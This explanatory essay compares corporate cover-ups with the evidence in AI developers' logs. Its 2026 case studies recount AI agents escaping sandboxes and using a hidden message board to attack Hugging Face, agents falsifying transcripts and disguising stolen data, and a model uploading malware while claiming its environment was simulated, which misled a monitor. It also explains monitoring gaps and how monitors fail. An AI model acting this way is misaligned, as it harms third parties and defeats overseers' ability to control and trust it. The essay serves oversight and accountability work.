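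Prosecutors later charged Volkswagen with obstruction under one of the post-Enron provisions, an offence listed in the Justice Department's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement*. Volkswagen had sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles in the United States with a "defeat device", according to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen Diesel Engine Vehicle Matters*. This software recognised an official emissions test and kept pollution within the legal limit only during the test. Good Morning America reported that prosecutors alleged employees created it in 2006, after failing to design an engine that would both meet new American standards and appeal to customers.

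Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the problem without help from an insider when they found that the cars' real-world emissions did not match their test results. When regulators confronted Volkswagen, it at first denied using a defeat device, then admitted it in September 2015, according to the Los Angeles Times (2017). The software had been created nine years earlier.

Volkswagen's general counsel acknowledged in court that employees kept deleting files even after the company admitted cheating. The deletions protected Volkswagen much less than shredding can protect a company when the only evidence is on paper, because hundreds of thousands of customers had the cars and anyone with the right equipment could measure the exhaust. The measurements could not show who had planned the cheating or why, so investigators also needed the company's records and witnesses. Volkswagen pleaded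 guilty in 2017 and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties.

### Antidepressants

Drug companies that want to sell a medicine in the United States must register their trials with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and specify in advance how they will collect and analyse the data. When they apply for approval, they must report the results using those methods and submit the raw data, which FDA statisticians check. In its application, a company can't leave out a disappointing trial or quietly change what a trial was meant to measure. Until fairly recently, though, it could do both when publishing in medical journals.

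Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, used the FDA's reviews to find out how often this happened. They identified 74 trials, with 12,564 patients in total, of 12 antidepressants approved between 1987 and 2004, and searched for a published report of each trial. When they found none, they contacted the company that sponsored the trial.

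| FDA's verdict on the trial | Trials | Published in line with the verdict | Published as positive despite the verdict | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

A doctor who read every published report would have found 51 trials, 48 of them (94%) apparently successful. The FDA had judged 38 of 74 trials (51%) successful. Of the 36 that had not clearly succeeded, only three were published that way, while 11 were published as successes. In those 11, the drug had failed on the measure chosen in advance, and the article highlighted some other result. Nine of those articles left out the failed measure.

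The drugs also looked stronger than they were. Turner and colleagues measured effect size as the difference between the drug and placebo groups' average results, divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual patients' results varied. The effect size was 0.41 in the journals and 0.31 in the full FDA data, so the published literature overstated the benefit by about a third. The drugs still outperformed placebo overall.

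Turner and colleagues could not tell whether sponsors had failed to submit their disappointing results, journals had rejected them, or both, so the missing trials are not proof that the companies concealed them. The FDA had all of the information. Researchers obtained its reviews of the eight older drugs through freedom of information requests, and the reviews of the four newer ones were on its website. Doctors had been prescribing some of these drugs for two decades before anyone published the full comparison.

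*Publication Bias in Antipsychotic Trials* (Turner, Knoepflmacher and Shapley, 2012) applied the same method to schizophrenia drugs and found a similar but smaller bias. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in a follow-up to the antidepressant study under the same title, examined 30 trials of four newer drugs. All 15 successful trials appeared in journals as successes. Of the 15 unsuccessful trials, seven (47%) were reported accurately, compared with 11% for the older drugs. The 2008 counts give 8% for the older drugs because the follow-up classified those trials slightly differently. The exaggeration in effect size was 0.05 for the newer drugs, half the 0.10 for the older ones.

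Between the time of the first group of drugs and the second, journals began to refuse trials that were not on a public register, and a 2007 law made registration compulsory for many trials. Those changes probably helped, but the evidence is limited. All eight trials that journals omitted or misdescribed involved just two of the four drugs, so the improvement could reflect the habits of a few companies. The government has also enforced the 2007 law weakly, and by the time of the follow-up it had left more than $5 billion in potential fines uncollected. Turner and colleagues think lawsuits and bad publicity might have produced much of the change without new rules.

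### What made exposure come sooner

The waits in the table are rough estimates of the time from the earliest known internal record to when outsiders had solid evidence.

| Case | What insiders knew | What survived | Who brought it out | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco | Link between smoking and lung cancer, 1953 | Files at companies, affiliates and law firms | A paralegal, then Minnesota | About 41 |
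| PFAS | Liver effects in rats, 1961 | Internal studies and memos | A lawyer suing DuPont | About 40 |
| Enron | False profits, from 1997 | Enron's accounts and some of Andersen's papers | Journalists, then regulators | About 4 |
| Volkswagen | Cheating software, 2006 | The cars | University researchers | 9 |
| Antidepressants | Failed trials of drugs approved from 1987 to 2004 | FDA reviews | Academics | About 4 to 21 |

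Most of the shorter waits were in cases where an outsider could check the company's claims without its cooperation. Enron had to publish accounts, so analysts and journalists could look for figures that made no sense. Outsiders could drive a Volkswagen and measure its emissions. C8 was harder to study. Until at least 1990, scientists could not buy the radioactively labelled form of the chemical that they needed to track it through the body. Gaber and colleagues think this may have held back independent research.

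AI models fall somewhere between Volkswagen's cars and C8. Outsiders can test a released model and may discover that it behaves differently than the company says, but they can't test a model that only the company's staff use. Outside tests are also much better at finding a persistent fault than a single event. Volkswagen's cars had the same fault on every journey, but if an AI agent broke out of a test environment one night in April, running the same model again in August might not reproduce the escape.

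Tobacco companies kept their secrets for a long time, but the evidence was hard to erase because the companies kept records about one another. R.J. Reynolds opened a laboratory in 1967 to test cigarette smoke on animals, and early results showed marked lung damage in mice. In 1970 it abruptly closed the laboratory and dismissed 26 scientists. The company maintained that its reasons were commercial, but a memo in BAT's files attributed the closure to a complaint from the president of Philip Morris and a tacit agreement among American cigarette companies not to do such research themselves. BAT's files also held the British scientists' report on their 1958 tour. Both documents would have survived even if R.J. Reynolds had destroyed all its own papers on the subject.

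A second copy helps only if someone can obtain it, which took a great deal of money in the tobacco cases. The law firm behind the most important suits of the 1980s asked to withdraw in 1993, after ten years, because of the cost. A lawyer for R.J. Reynolds had boasted in 1988 that the company won such cases by making its opponents spend all their money. A state government and a large insurer were much harder to outspend. Minnesota sued only a year after the firm gave up, over largely the same conduct, and obtained roughly 20 times as many pages of documents as the 1980s cases had.

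Advance registration of drug trials lets outsiders see which results are missing. Minnesota's lawyers had to guess which studies the tobacco companies had done, whereas Turner and colleagues started with a list of 74 trials and could name each one for which they found no publication.

### Cases that never came out

Most of these cases are known only because the secret got out, so they can't show how often concealed failures are exposed. They also probably make concealment look shorter than it is. Suppose ten companies each began hiding a failure in 1990. Four failures came out after ten years, and six are still hidden today. Someone who studied only the known cases would conclude that such secrets last ten years, when most have already lasted 36.

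The same problem weakens any explanation of why some secrets came out sooner. Many failures may have stayed hidden even though other companies had copies of the records or the company responsible faced well-funded opponents. Comparing tobacco with Volkswagen can suggest which conditions help bring secrets out, but four exposed cases from different industries can't show how much each condition matters.

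The antidepressant study largely avoids this problem, because the FDA's list included trials whether or not anyone published them. It also shows how badly visible cases can mislead. Judging by the journals, 3 of 51 trials, or 6%, had failed to show a clear benefit. The true figure was 36 of 74, or 49%, about eight times as high. Even a careful reader of the journals could not have discovered this, since most of the missing failures were unpublished and the rest were described as successes.

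Turner and colleagues chose drugs that the FDA had approved, so the list leaves out trials of rejected drugs and trials that companies ran after approval. The public versions of the reviews were not always complete either. *Initial Severity and Antidepressant Benefits*, which also used FDA files, found that the agency's disclosures left out the average improvement for nine trials in which the drug had failed to beat placebo. The researchers found data for four of them on a company website.

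The finding that journals accurately reported 8% of disappointing trials is sound for one group of drugs, but it is weak evidence of how often AI developers hide their failures. The method could apply to AI more readily than the figure does. If developers had to register their safety tests with an outside body before running them, that body could count the tests whose results never appeared. The main difficulty is that developers could run tests privately first and register only those they expected their models to pass. Drug companies can't easily do this because a trial takes hundreds of patients and months of work, whereas an AI developer can run many safety tests in an afternoon.

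## What AI developers' logs can reveal

An AI developer can run thousands of safety tests without announcing any of them, but each run normally leaves a transcript. Searching those transcripts is probably the easiest way to find a hidden failure, because the developer already has the evidence and nobody has to risk a job or file a lawsuit to get it. In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic found evidence of serious failures in their own records, though in several cases it had been there for months.

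### What developers record, and who reads it

During training, a model attempts huge numbers of practice tasks, and software scores each attempt. Before release, staff test the model on set problems, often in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to isolate it from other systems. Training, testing and customers' conversations with a released model can all produce transcripts.

Ordinary computer systems also keep logs. A server records the requests it receives, a cloud account records who signed in, and a security tool records unusual connections. These logs can show what a model did even if nobody kept a record of its reasoning, but they rarely show why it did it.

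A single transcript can be very long. In the four incidents Anthropic found, each run lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. In one, the model took more than 1,800 actions before it first came across the real company's system it later attacked. Someone who read only the first thousand actions would probably have seen an ordinary exercise.

The number of transcripts is a bigger problem. Anthropic's widest search covered about 481 million. A person who judged one transcript a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 4,000 years to read them all. Developers therefore have AI models do most of the reading, and people see only what the models pass on. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covered only about 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face attack, but its investigators still had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that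 were often unreliable.

Automated monitoring also covers only part of the activity. The blog rud.is (2026) describes how Anthropic monitored its internal use of Claude, based on the company's August risk report. A monitoring model checked 25% of the high-impact actions that common coding agents took, but only 0.2% of most other internal traffic in which a model used tools. A second stage removed false alarms, and about 50 runs a week reached human researchers. The system did not cover all use of agents, and there were simple ways to turn it off.

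Sampling works well for common faults and badly for rare ones. If 0.2% of runs are sampled, a fault has to occur about 350 times to have an even chance of being sampled at least once (0.998³⁴⁷ ≈ 0.5). Anthropic's four incidents involved seven runs, and a 0.2% sample would have had about a 1.4% chance of including any of them. The company's actual rate for tests may have been higher. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) says only that, before July, the company monitored some high-risk tests in real time but generally reviewed just a sample of test transcripts, after the runs had finished. The company has since extended monitoring to most of its internal use of agents.

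### The Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity problems. No model had solved 198 of those problems, and some may be impossible. The agents worked in sandboxes without direct internet access, but they could download software through Artifactory, a server inside OpenAI. They left one another messages on this server and exploited flaws in it to reach the internet.

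OpenAI's August 26 technical report gives the fullest chronology. The earliest sign was on April 20, when an agent wrote a file to Artifactory. On May 12, during a training run, an agent that lacked a file it needed left a note asking other agents to upload it. Others found the note and added their own. By May 26, agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. Around the same time, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and noticed some of the forbidden internet access.

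Also on May 26, agents in an unrelated run used Hugging Face login tokens they had found on the public internet to set up a relay on Hugging Face. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July attack, but its records already showed agents misusing Hugging Face accounts more than six weeks before the breach.

On June 26, agents gained administrator control of Artifactory. The next day a security tool detected them scanning OpenAI's internal network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and found that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. The agents then sent Artifactory so much traffic that it went down late on July 4. Responders investigated on July 5 and found an unauthorised user account and other signs that someone had taken control of the server. They took it offline, saved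 its storage and blocked the routes they knew about. Cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7, and agents reached the internet again on July 8.

Between July 11 and July 13, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took passwords and other credentials, and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on July 16 in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company could tell that AI agents had carried out the attack but did not know which model they used. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

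OpenAI's alert on July 19 concerned a separate attack by agents on its own systems, and at first nobody connected it to Hugging Face. On July 20, responders investigating that attack found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face said it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. Its investigators had also found the name of OpenAI's server and the same outside storage account. OpenAI (2026) announced on July 21 that its models were responsible.

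The table gives the time between each piece of evidence and July 20, when OpenAI linked its agents to the breach.

| Date | Evidence | Days until July 20 |
|---|---|---|
| April 20 | First file written to Artifactory by an agent | 91 |
| May 26 | Internet access through Artifactory | 55 |
| June 27 | Alert about scanning of the internal network | 23 |
| July 5 | Signs of administrator control of Artifactory | 15 |
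| July 11 | First commands run on Hugging Face's servers | 9 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face's public notice | 4 |
| July 19 | Alert about attacks on OpenAI's own systems | 1 |

Much of this failure was recorded in OpenAI's logs, but nobody at the company had yet noticed the breach there. Staff had, however, seen parts of the agents' activity in late May, on June 27 and on July 5, and each time they treated it as a smaller problem than it was. OpenAI says its incident response leaders did not know about the message board in early July or understand why it mattered. The June 27 alert came two weeks before the first commands ran on Hugging Face's servers, so acting on it might have prevented the breach.

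OpenAI says that its current monitoring, which checks models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but an attack is easier to catch once engineers have studied it. The June 27 alert also shows that people can receive a warning and still let a test continue.

OpenAI told the public about the breach within a day of making the connection, but its July 21 statement left out the earlier warnings. It told a security conference about the message board on August 5 and set out the missed signals in the technical report, 36 days after the first statement. That report still left out the exact instructions researchers had given the agents (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). An investigation of this size takes time, so the delay alone doesn't prove that OpenAI was hiding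 the warnings, but California alleges in a lawsuit that the company stayed silent about other losses of control.

Hugging Face first tried to analyse more than 17,000 logged events with leading commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the work because the logs were full of real attack commands. Staff switched to GLM-5.2, a model they could run on their own computers, and finished in hours what they say would normally take days.

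Hugging Face later published a timeline that reconstructed about 17,600 actions from logs in a sandbox the agents had used, according to an extract in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The agents had disguised much of the data they took. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that a simple search of the logs recovered only 25% of the stolen secrets, and that investigators found the rest by reproducing the agents' encoding key. Hugging Face's security systems had also produced warnings during the attack, but nobody connected them in time.

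Still, Hugging Face's records were valuable because OpenAI did not control them. They contained the name of an OpenAI server, so Hugging Face might eventually have identified the source even if OpenAI had missed its July 19 alert or kept quiet about what it found. The tobacco companies' files on one another similarly protected against a single company's silence.

### Anthropic's search of its own logs

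Anthropic's transcripts already contained evidence of its incidents, but the company didn't look for it until OpenAI's disclosure prompted a search. Anthropic began searching its 141,006 test runs on July 23 and found the first three incidents within a day. It contacted the affected organisations on July 27 and published its findings on July 30.

The earliest of the three, from April, had gone unread for about three months. Anthropic acknowledged that monitoring the tests in real time could have revealed the problem sooner.

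The fourth incident, from January, went unnoticed until August because the first search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic had used an AI agent for that search so it could cover the many files quickly. During the January run, the model had tried to abandon its task eight times, which might have caught the attention of anyone who read the transcript.

The wider search that followed covered all transcripts from the team that runs Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, as well as many other tests and training runs. Software first checked the transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and the Claude model reviewed only the 9.2 million (about 1.9% of the total) that had them. The search found nothing else as severe.

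### What a clean scan proves

The scan is good evidence that Anthropic's transcripts do not contain large numbers of similar break-ins. The strength of this evidence depends on what share of break-ins the scan can detect, and the only check available is that it caught all four incidents Anthropic already knew about.

The scan caught all four incidents, but four is a small sample. A scan with only a 47% chance of catching any one incident would still catch all four about 5% of the time (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05), so by the usual statistical standard the result rules out only detection rates below about 47%. Even at 47%, though, the scan would probably catch at least one of several hidden incidents. It would miss a single incident 53% of the time, but it would miss all five out of five only about 4% of the time (0.53⁵ ≈ 0.04).

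That calculation assumes that the scan misses each incident independently, which may be wrong. The four known incidents all came from tests built by the same outside partner, so a scan that catches them might not catch a different kind of break-in. A Claude model reviewing other Claude models' transcripts might also make the same mistake every time. The scan could then miss five incidents with the same misleading feature almost as easily as one.

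Anthropic found this kind of mistake in a different monitor, which checks for sabotage and reckless behaviour. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public library of code. The model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated this as true and flagged only about 1% of its actions. When Anthropic removed the model's written reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

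In another incident, an internal research model broke into a real company's system and then realised, in its reasoning, that the target was real. The monitor flagged the incident because of that reasoning and did not flag the actions and results on their own, so it would have missed the incident if the reasoning had been removed. Reasoning can therefore mislead a monitor, but it can also contain an admission that the monitor would otherwise miss. A developer could run one monitor with the reasoning and one without, and investigate whatever either one flags, but that would produce more false alarms.

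At this scale, even a low rate of false alarms would create a lot of work. If a reviewing model wrongly flagged one in every thousand of the 9.2 million transcripts, people would have about 9,200 harmless ones to check. At 50 a week, that would take about three and a half years. A company could set the model to flag fewer transcripts, but the model would then miss more real incidents. People can also mistake correct warnings for false alarms. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes done this with warnings about flawed training tasks, which left those tasks in use for longer.

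The scan also provides little evidence about failures that don't involve the internet. If a model deceived a user or secretly damaged code in a transcript with no web address, Claude would never have reviewed that transcript. Finding "nothing as severe" also doesn't rule out milder problems. In an earlier check of recent tests, Anthropic found that its models had exploited several faulty sandboxes, though none of these cases led to a break-in elsewhere.

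A better test would be for an outsider to plant realistic fake incidents in the logs before a scan. If the scan found 45 of 50, its detection rate for incidents like those would be about 90%. The test would not measure how well the scan finds failures that nobody has thought to imitate, but it would be more informative than four cases the company had already studied.

### Showing that nobody has changed a log

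Outsiders who see a log also need to know that nobody has altered it. The developer, or an intruder with enough access, could delete an embarrassing entry. On July 19, OpenAI's agents read 956 of the company's stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool.

A tamper-evident log makes later changes detectable. It uses a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a short code called a hash. The same text always produces the same hash, while even a tiny change produces a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash. Each entry's hash covers both its own text and the hash before it. If H is the hash function, then

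h₁ = H(entry 1)

h₂ = H(entry 2, h₁)

h₃ = H(entry 3, h₂).

The developer sends the latest hash, h₃, to an outsider such as a regulator. Suppose someone later rewrites the second entry. The hashes below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Original text | Original hash | Text after the change | New hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00 Test starts | a71c | 09:00 Test starts | a71c |
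| 2 | 09:05 Agent reaches the internet | 5e09 | 09:05 Agent installs software | 88d4 |
| 3 | 09:10 Test ends | c3f2 | 09:10 Test ends | 1b6e |

The third entry's text is the same, but its hash is different because the calculation includes the second entry's hash. When the developer hands over the altered log, the outsider calculates 1b6e, compares it with the c3f2 on file and knows that something has changed. The outsider does not need to see the log until there is a reason to check it.

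A chain like this is slow to check when the log is large. Proving that an early entry is genuine requires recalculating every hash from that entry to the end, which could take hundreds of millions of steps. A tree is much faster to check. The developer hashes each entry, combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats this until one hash remains. The outsider keeps this last hash, called the root.

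With four entries, for example, the root combines one hash for entries 1 and 2 with another for entries 3 and 4. To prove that entry 3 is genuine, the developer supplies that entry, the hash of entry 4 and the combined hash of entries 1 and 2. The outsider can then compute the root and compare it with the one on file. The proof requires two hashes for a log of four entries, and one more each time the log doubles. Since 2²⁹ is about 537 million, 29 hashes are enough for a log of 481 million transcripts. At 32 bytes each, the hashes would take up less than a kilobyte.

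This would let a developer show an investigator one transcript and prove that it matches the original log, without revealing the others. Web browsers already rely on public logs of this type to check websites' security certificates.

A tamper-evident log protects entries only once an outsider has received a hash of them. If the developer sends a hash each night, someone could rewrite that day's entries in the afternoon and nobody would know. The log also preserves any entries that were false when they were written. METR found that OpenAI's agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, all on a small scale. OpenAI said that no tampering it had observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see.

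Missing entries are just as hard to detect. When Microsoft's Copilot opened files without logging the access, a chain of hashes would have looked intact, because the missing entries had never been in the chain. The best way to find such gaps is to compare the log with another system's records. For example, an investigator could compare the number of transcripts with the number of test runs on the developer's computing bills.

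Tamper-evident logs would have done little to speed up the discoveries at OpenAI and Anthropic, where the evidence survived but people did not read or understand it. They would be more useful against a company that had read its logs and wanted to change them before a regulator or court saw them.

### How long developers must keep logs

Routine deletion can also destroy logs. Anthropic generally stores transcripts from its standard tests, which helps explain why a run from January still existed in August.

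Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires that "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that employers use in hiring, be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Under Article 19, the companies that provide these systems must keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law provides otherwise. Organisations that use the systems have a similar duty, according to the privacy association IAPP. The German privacy site datenschutz notizen adds that providers must give the authorities access to the logs on request.

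These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that came into force on July 27, according to the law firm Cooley. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the rules will apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education, migration and biometrics, and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules.

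Even then, the logging duties would probably not cover records like those from the Hugging Face attack. The duties apply to high-risk systems. The agents in that attack were running inside OpenAI's own private cybersecurity tests, and the main model was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so it is unlikely to count as high-risk.

A six-month retention period may also be too short. Anthropic's April incident was discovered within six months, but its January incident took longer. If Anthropic had deleted each transcript after exactly six months, the January transcript would have been gone by the end of July, before anyone found it.

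Authorities can ask a company to keep records once they know about a problem, but this protects only records that still exist. After the Hugging Face attack, several state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve internal documents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

Privacy law can limit how long developers keep logs. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, companies may keep personal data only for as long as they need it for a particular purpose, and people can often ask a company to delete data about them. A chatbot's logs may include details of its users' medical problems or family life. A developer that keeps every conversation for years in case some contain evidence of a failure may struggle to justify this under the GDPR.

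The AI Act does not fully settle this conflict, because its six-month minimum does not apply where data protection law requires something else. A company therefore has to decide how to reconcile the two. The European Commission has also proposed changes to the GDPR, but these were still under negotiation in August 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

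The conflict should be milder for safety tests, because most of them use invented people and companies. So developers could keep test transcripts for years while deleting customers' conversations much sooner. But when a test goes wrong, the model can collect real data. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 broke into a company's database and downloaded information about its users. The transcript is evidence of a serious failure, but it may also contain personal data that Anthropic had no right to collect.

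A tamper-evident log could help with part of this problem. The developer could delete the personal data but keep the hash of the original entry, which would prove that the entry had existed and that someone had removed part of it. If the deleted text was short, such as a phone number, someone might recover it by hashing every possibility until one matched. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random number to each entry before hashing it, then deleting that number along with the data. The hash would still not show whether the developer had also removed evidence of the failure.

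## What outside investigators are allowed to find

A developer usually decides which outsiders can read its logs. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI gave access to researchers from METR and from Redwood Research, an organisation that studies how to keep AI systems under control. They published their findings on August 26, 2026, the same day as OpenAI's account. OpenAI's report was 37 pages long and the researchers' was 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

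### Six days at OpenAI

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood did the work. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits and interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the files. The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask staff for each set of data.

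OpenAI also set the official review period, June 26 to July 13, but almost every transcript the investigators saw came from July 7 or later, so in practice they examined one week. Both sides agreed on seven questions. Six covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the design of the ExploitGym test had contributed. The question is reasonable, since METR found that impossible tasks had pushed agents towards cheating, but the answer also shifts some responsibility to the people who built the test.

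OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except a general description of the terms. The investigators could say whether it had made important cuts, and they say it made none beyond those noted in the text. The private version sent to OpenAI quoted the agents' written reasoning more than 100 times, but OpenAI allowed only 30 quotations in the public version. The investigators paraphrased some of the rest.

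### Checking for missing files

OpenAI originally planned a single two-day visit. Its staff supplied about 80 transcripts and then roughly 200 more, which they had picked by searching for signs of the break-in. The investigators could not tell how many relevant transcripts the search had missed.

The investigators could compare the transcripts with a copy of the message board that the agents had used. They picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could match only three of those to an agent. OpenAI then ran a larger version of the test and estimated that the transcripts covered about 30% of the relevant activity.

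For the third visit, OpenAI used a much simpler search that looked for any test run mentioning the board's location, and gave the investigators nearly 1,200 transcripts. This time they traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that had produced them, and believed they had found the agent behind six more. They concluded that their transcripts came from agents responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board. Because some transcripts had gaps, the files recorded a little over 90% of the board's activity.

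The test let the investigators measure what they were missing without relying on OpenAI's account. It still depended on the copy of the board that OpenAI made on July 20, after agents had gained enough control of its systems to edit messages. METR thought such editing unlikely but could not rule it out.

The extra visits also changed the findings. The investigators did not learn until the third visit that agents had falsified small parts of some transcripts. An earlier search for deception had missed this. If OpenAI had kept to its original plan, the investigators would have published a report based on less than a third of the evidence.

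### What the investigation added

OpenAI's report concentrated on how the breach moved through its computer systems, while METR and Redwood showed how many agents had taken part and why. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 of them joined the attack. Of 533 agents that had been using the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part.

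The investigators also revised the account of the agents' motive. Early coverage, including The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, described the goal as stealing solutions to the test. METR found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, because many were already confident that their own task was impossible.

Many agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and some called it unethical. The investigators searched all of the transcripts and found between three and six agents that had thought about warning a human. None of those agents did so, some because they reasoned that reporting was not their job and others because they reasoned that they had no way to do it. On this evidence, a developer can't rely on its agents to report one another.

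### What the terms left out

The investigation's scope excluded the agents' later takeover of parts of OpenAI's own systems and the earlier episodes during training. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its response to the incident and its plans to prevent another. The investigators could not ask whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour had arisen in training or whether the agents had broken into other companies for unrelated reasons.

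None of the seven questions covered what OpenAI's staff had known, or when. The investigation therefore could not establish whether OpenAI had concealed anything, and the public learned of the missed warnings from the company's own report. The interviews went slightly beyond the seven questions, and several OpenAI researchers told the investigators that models had been setting up unauthorised message boards since at least May.

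In July, shortly before it reached its agreement with OpenAI, METR described what a fuller investigation would need. The table compares that list, as The Decoder reported it, with what the investigators got.

| What a full investigation needs | What METR and Redwood had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | Only GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for about 5% of the agents |
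| Complete transcripts, or the test environments | About 1,300 transcripts, nearly all from one week |
| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers |
| Searches of training data for similar behaviour | None |
| Weeks or months | Six days on site |

The gap in the first row is especially serious. About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI shut down and encrypted after the incident. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible precaution with a dangerous model, but it limited the investigators to reading what the model had done. They could not test what it would have done if, for example, its task had been solvable.

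### Whether this counts as independent

Critics of the arrangement argued that nobody would call it independent in another industry. OpenAI picked the investigators, the dates and much of the evidence, and it could cut what they wrote or decline to invite them again. The critics thought OpenAI got the good publicity of an outside review without facing a real one. Some wanted AI companies to give investigators the kind of access that America's transport safety board has after a plane crash, and wanted the law to compel any company that refused.

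METR and Redwood, by contrast, wrote that bringing in outsiders so early was very valuable and that the exercise set an excellent precedent. OpenAI had supplied unredacted transcripts while its own inquiry was still going on, and had twice extended an investigation that it could have ended after two days. Demanding full access might have led to no outside report, since no law required OpenAI to accept one.

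METR depends on good working relationships with developers, and the three investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting anyone in after the next serious incident. They acknowledged that this had influenced some of their judgement calls during drafting and editing, but they stood by their conclusions.

An investigator can be free to reach its own conclusions without being free to choose what it examines. METR and Redwood seem to have had considerable freedom to reach their own conclusions. Their account of 700 agents attacking another company is unflattering to OpenAI, and they published their doubts about their own data. They had much less freedom to choose what they examined, and that probably limited the findings more than the redactions did. Readers can see where a sentence is missing and ask about it, but nobody can say what the investigators would have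 found in the files on the attack against OpenAI itself.

### Relying on AI to read the files

Many of the transcripts were several million tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that AI models process), so the investigators had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators did not have time to read in full. The investigators ran 12 searches of the full set of transcripts for particular kinds of behaviour, but read little of the analysis from several of these searches.

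METR gives three reasons for caution. The first is ordinary error. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. The investigators caught those mistakes, some only after a while, and expect they missed others.

A second problem was bias, as GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and gave it an innocent description. GPT-5.6 Sol's analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators had another analysis agent review the case, and it suggested that the first analysis might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, since other agents had approved it.

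The third reason is that GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not exclude the possibility that it lied to them about what it read. They noticed no case of this, but they were not confident that they would have. A model from another developer would have had no part in the incident, but it could still share some of the same biases, so people would also need to read passages selected at random rather than by a model.

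This affects some findings more than others. The investigators could check the transcript to see whether an agent had written a particular message. A statement that agents rarely tried to deceive humans is much weaker evidence, because it depends on a model having detected every case.

### When the reader can't see the evidence

METR has worked with several developers on different terms. Its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which gave METR access to their most capable internal models and a large amount of private information. According to The Decoder, the report documented 44 incidents in which AI agents had deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including by escaping test environments, inventing results and trying to hide what they had done.

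A survey of four companies can show that a problem is common to the industry, which an investigation of one incident can't. But a survey can miss failures that the companies haven't found. Records of two of Anthropic's break-ins were in its logs, unread, when the report came out, so the company could not have told METR about them.

Anthropic later signed an agreement letting METR investigate all four of its incidents, on considerably broader terms than OpenAI's. METR has eight weeks, which the two sides can extend, and Anthropic says it intends to allow as much time as METR thinks necessary. METR can see transcripts from outside the incident periods, and employees have permission to share confidential information. That permission could matter a great deal to staff, because in October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute that, by one researcher's account, concerned communication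 with METR.

Broad access doesn't guarantee that the public will see much. In a separate study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR saw unreleased test scores and interviewed staff. Anthropic then removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said it was protecting confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose the cuts and list important evidence it could not discuss.

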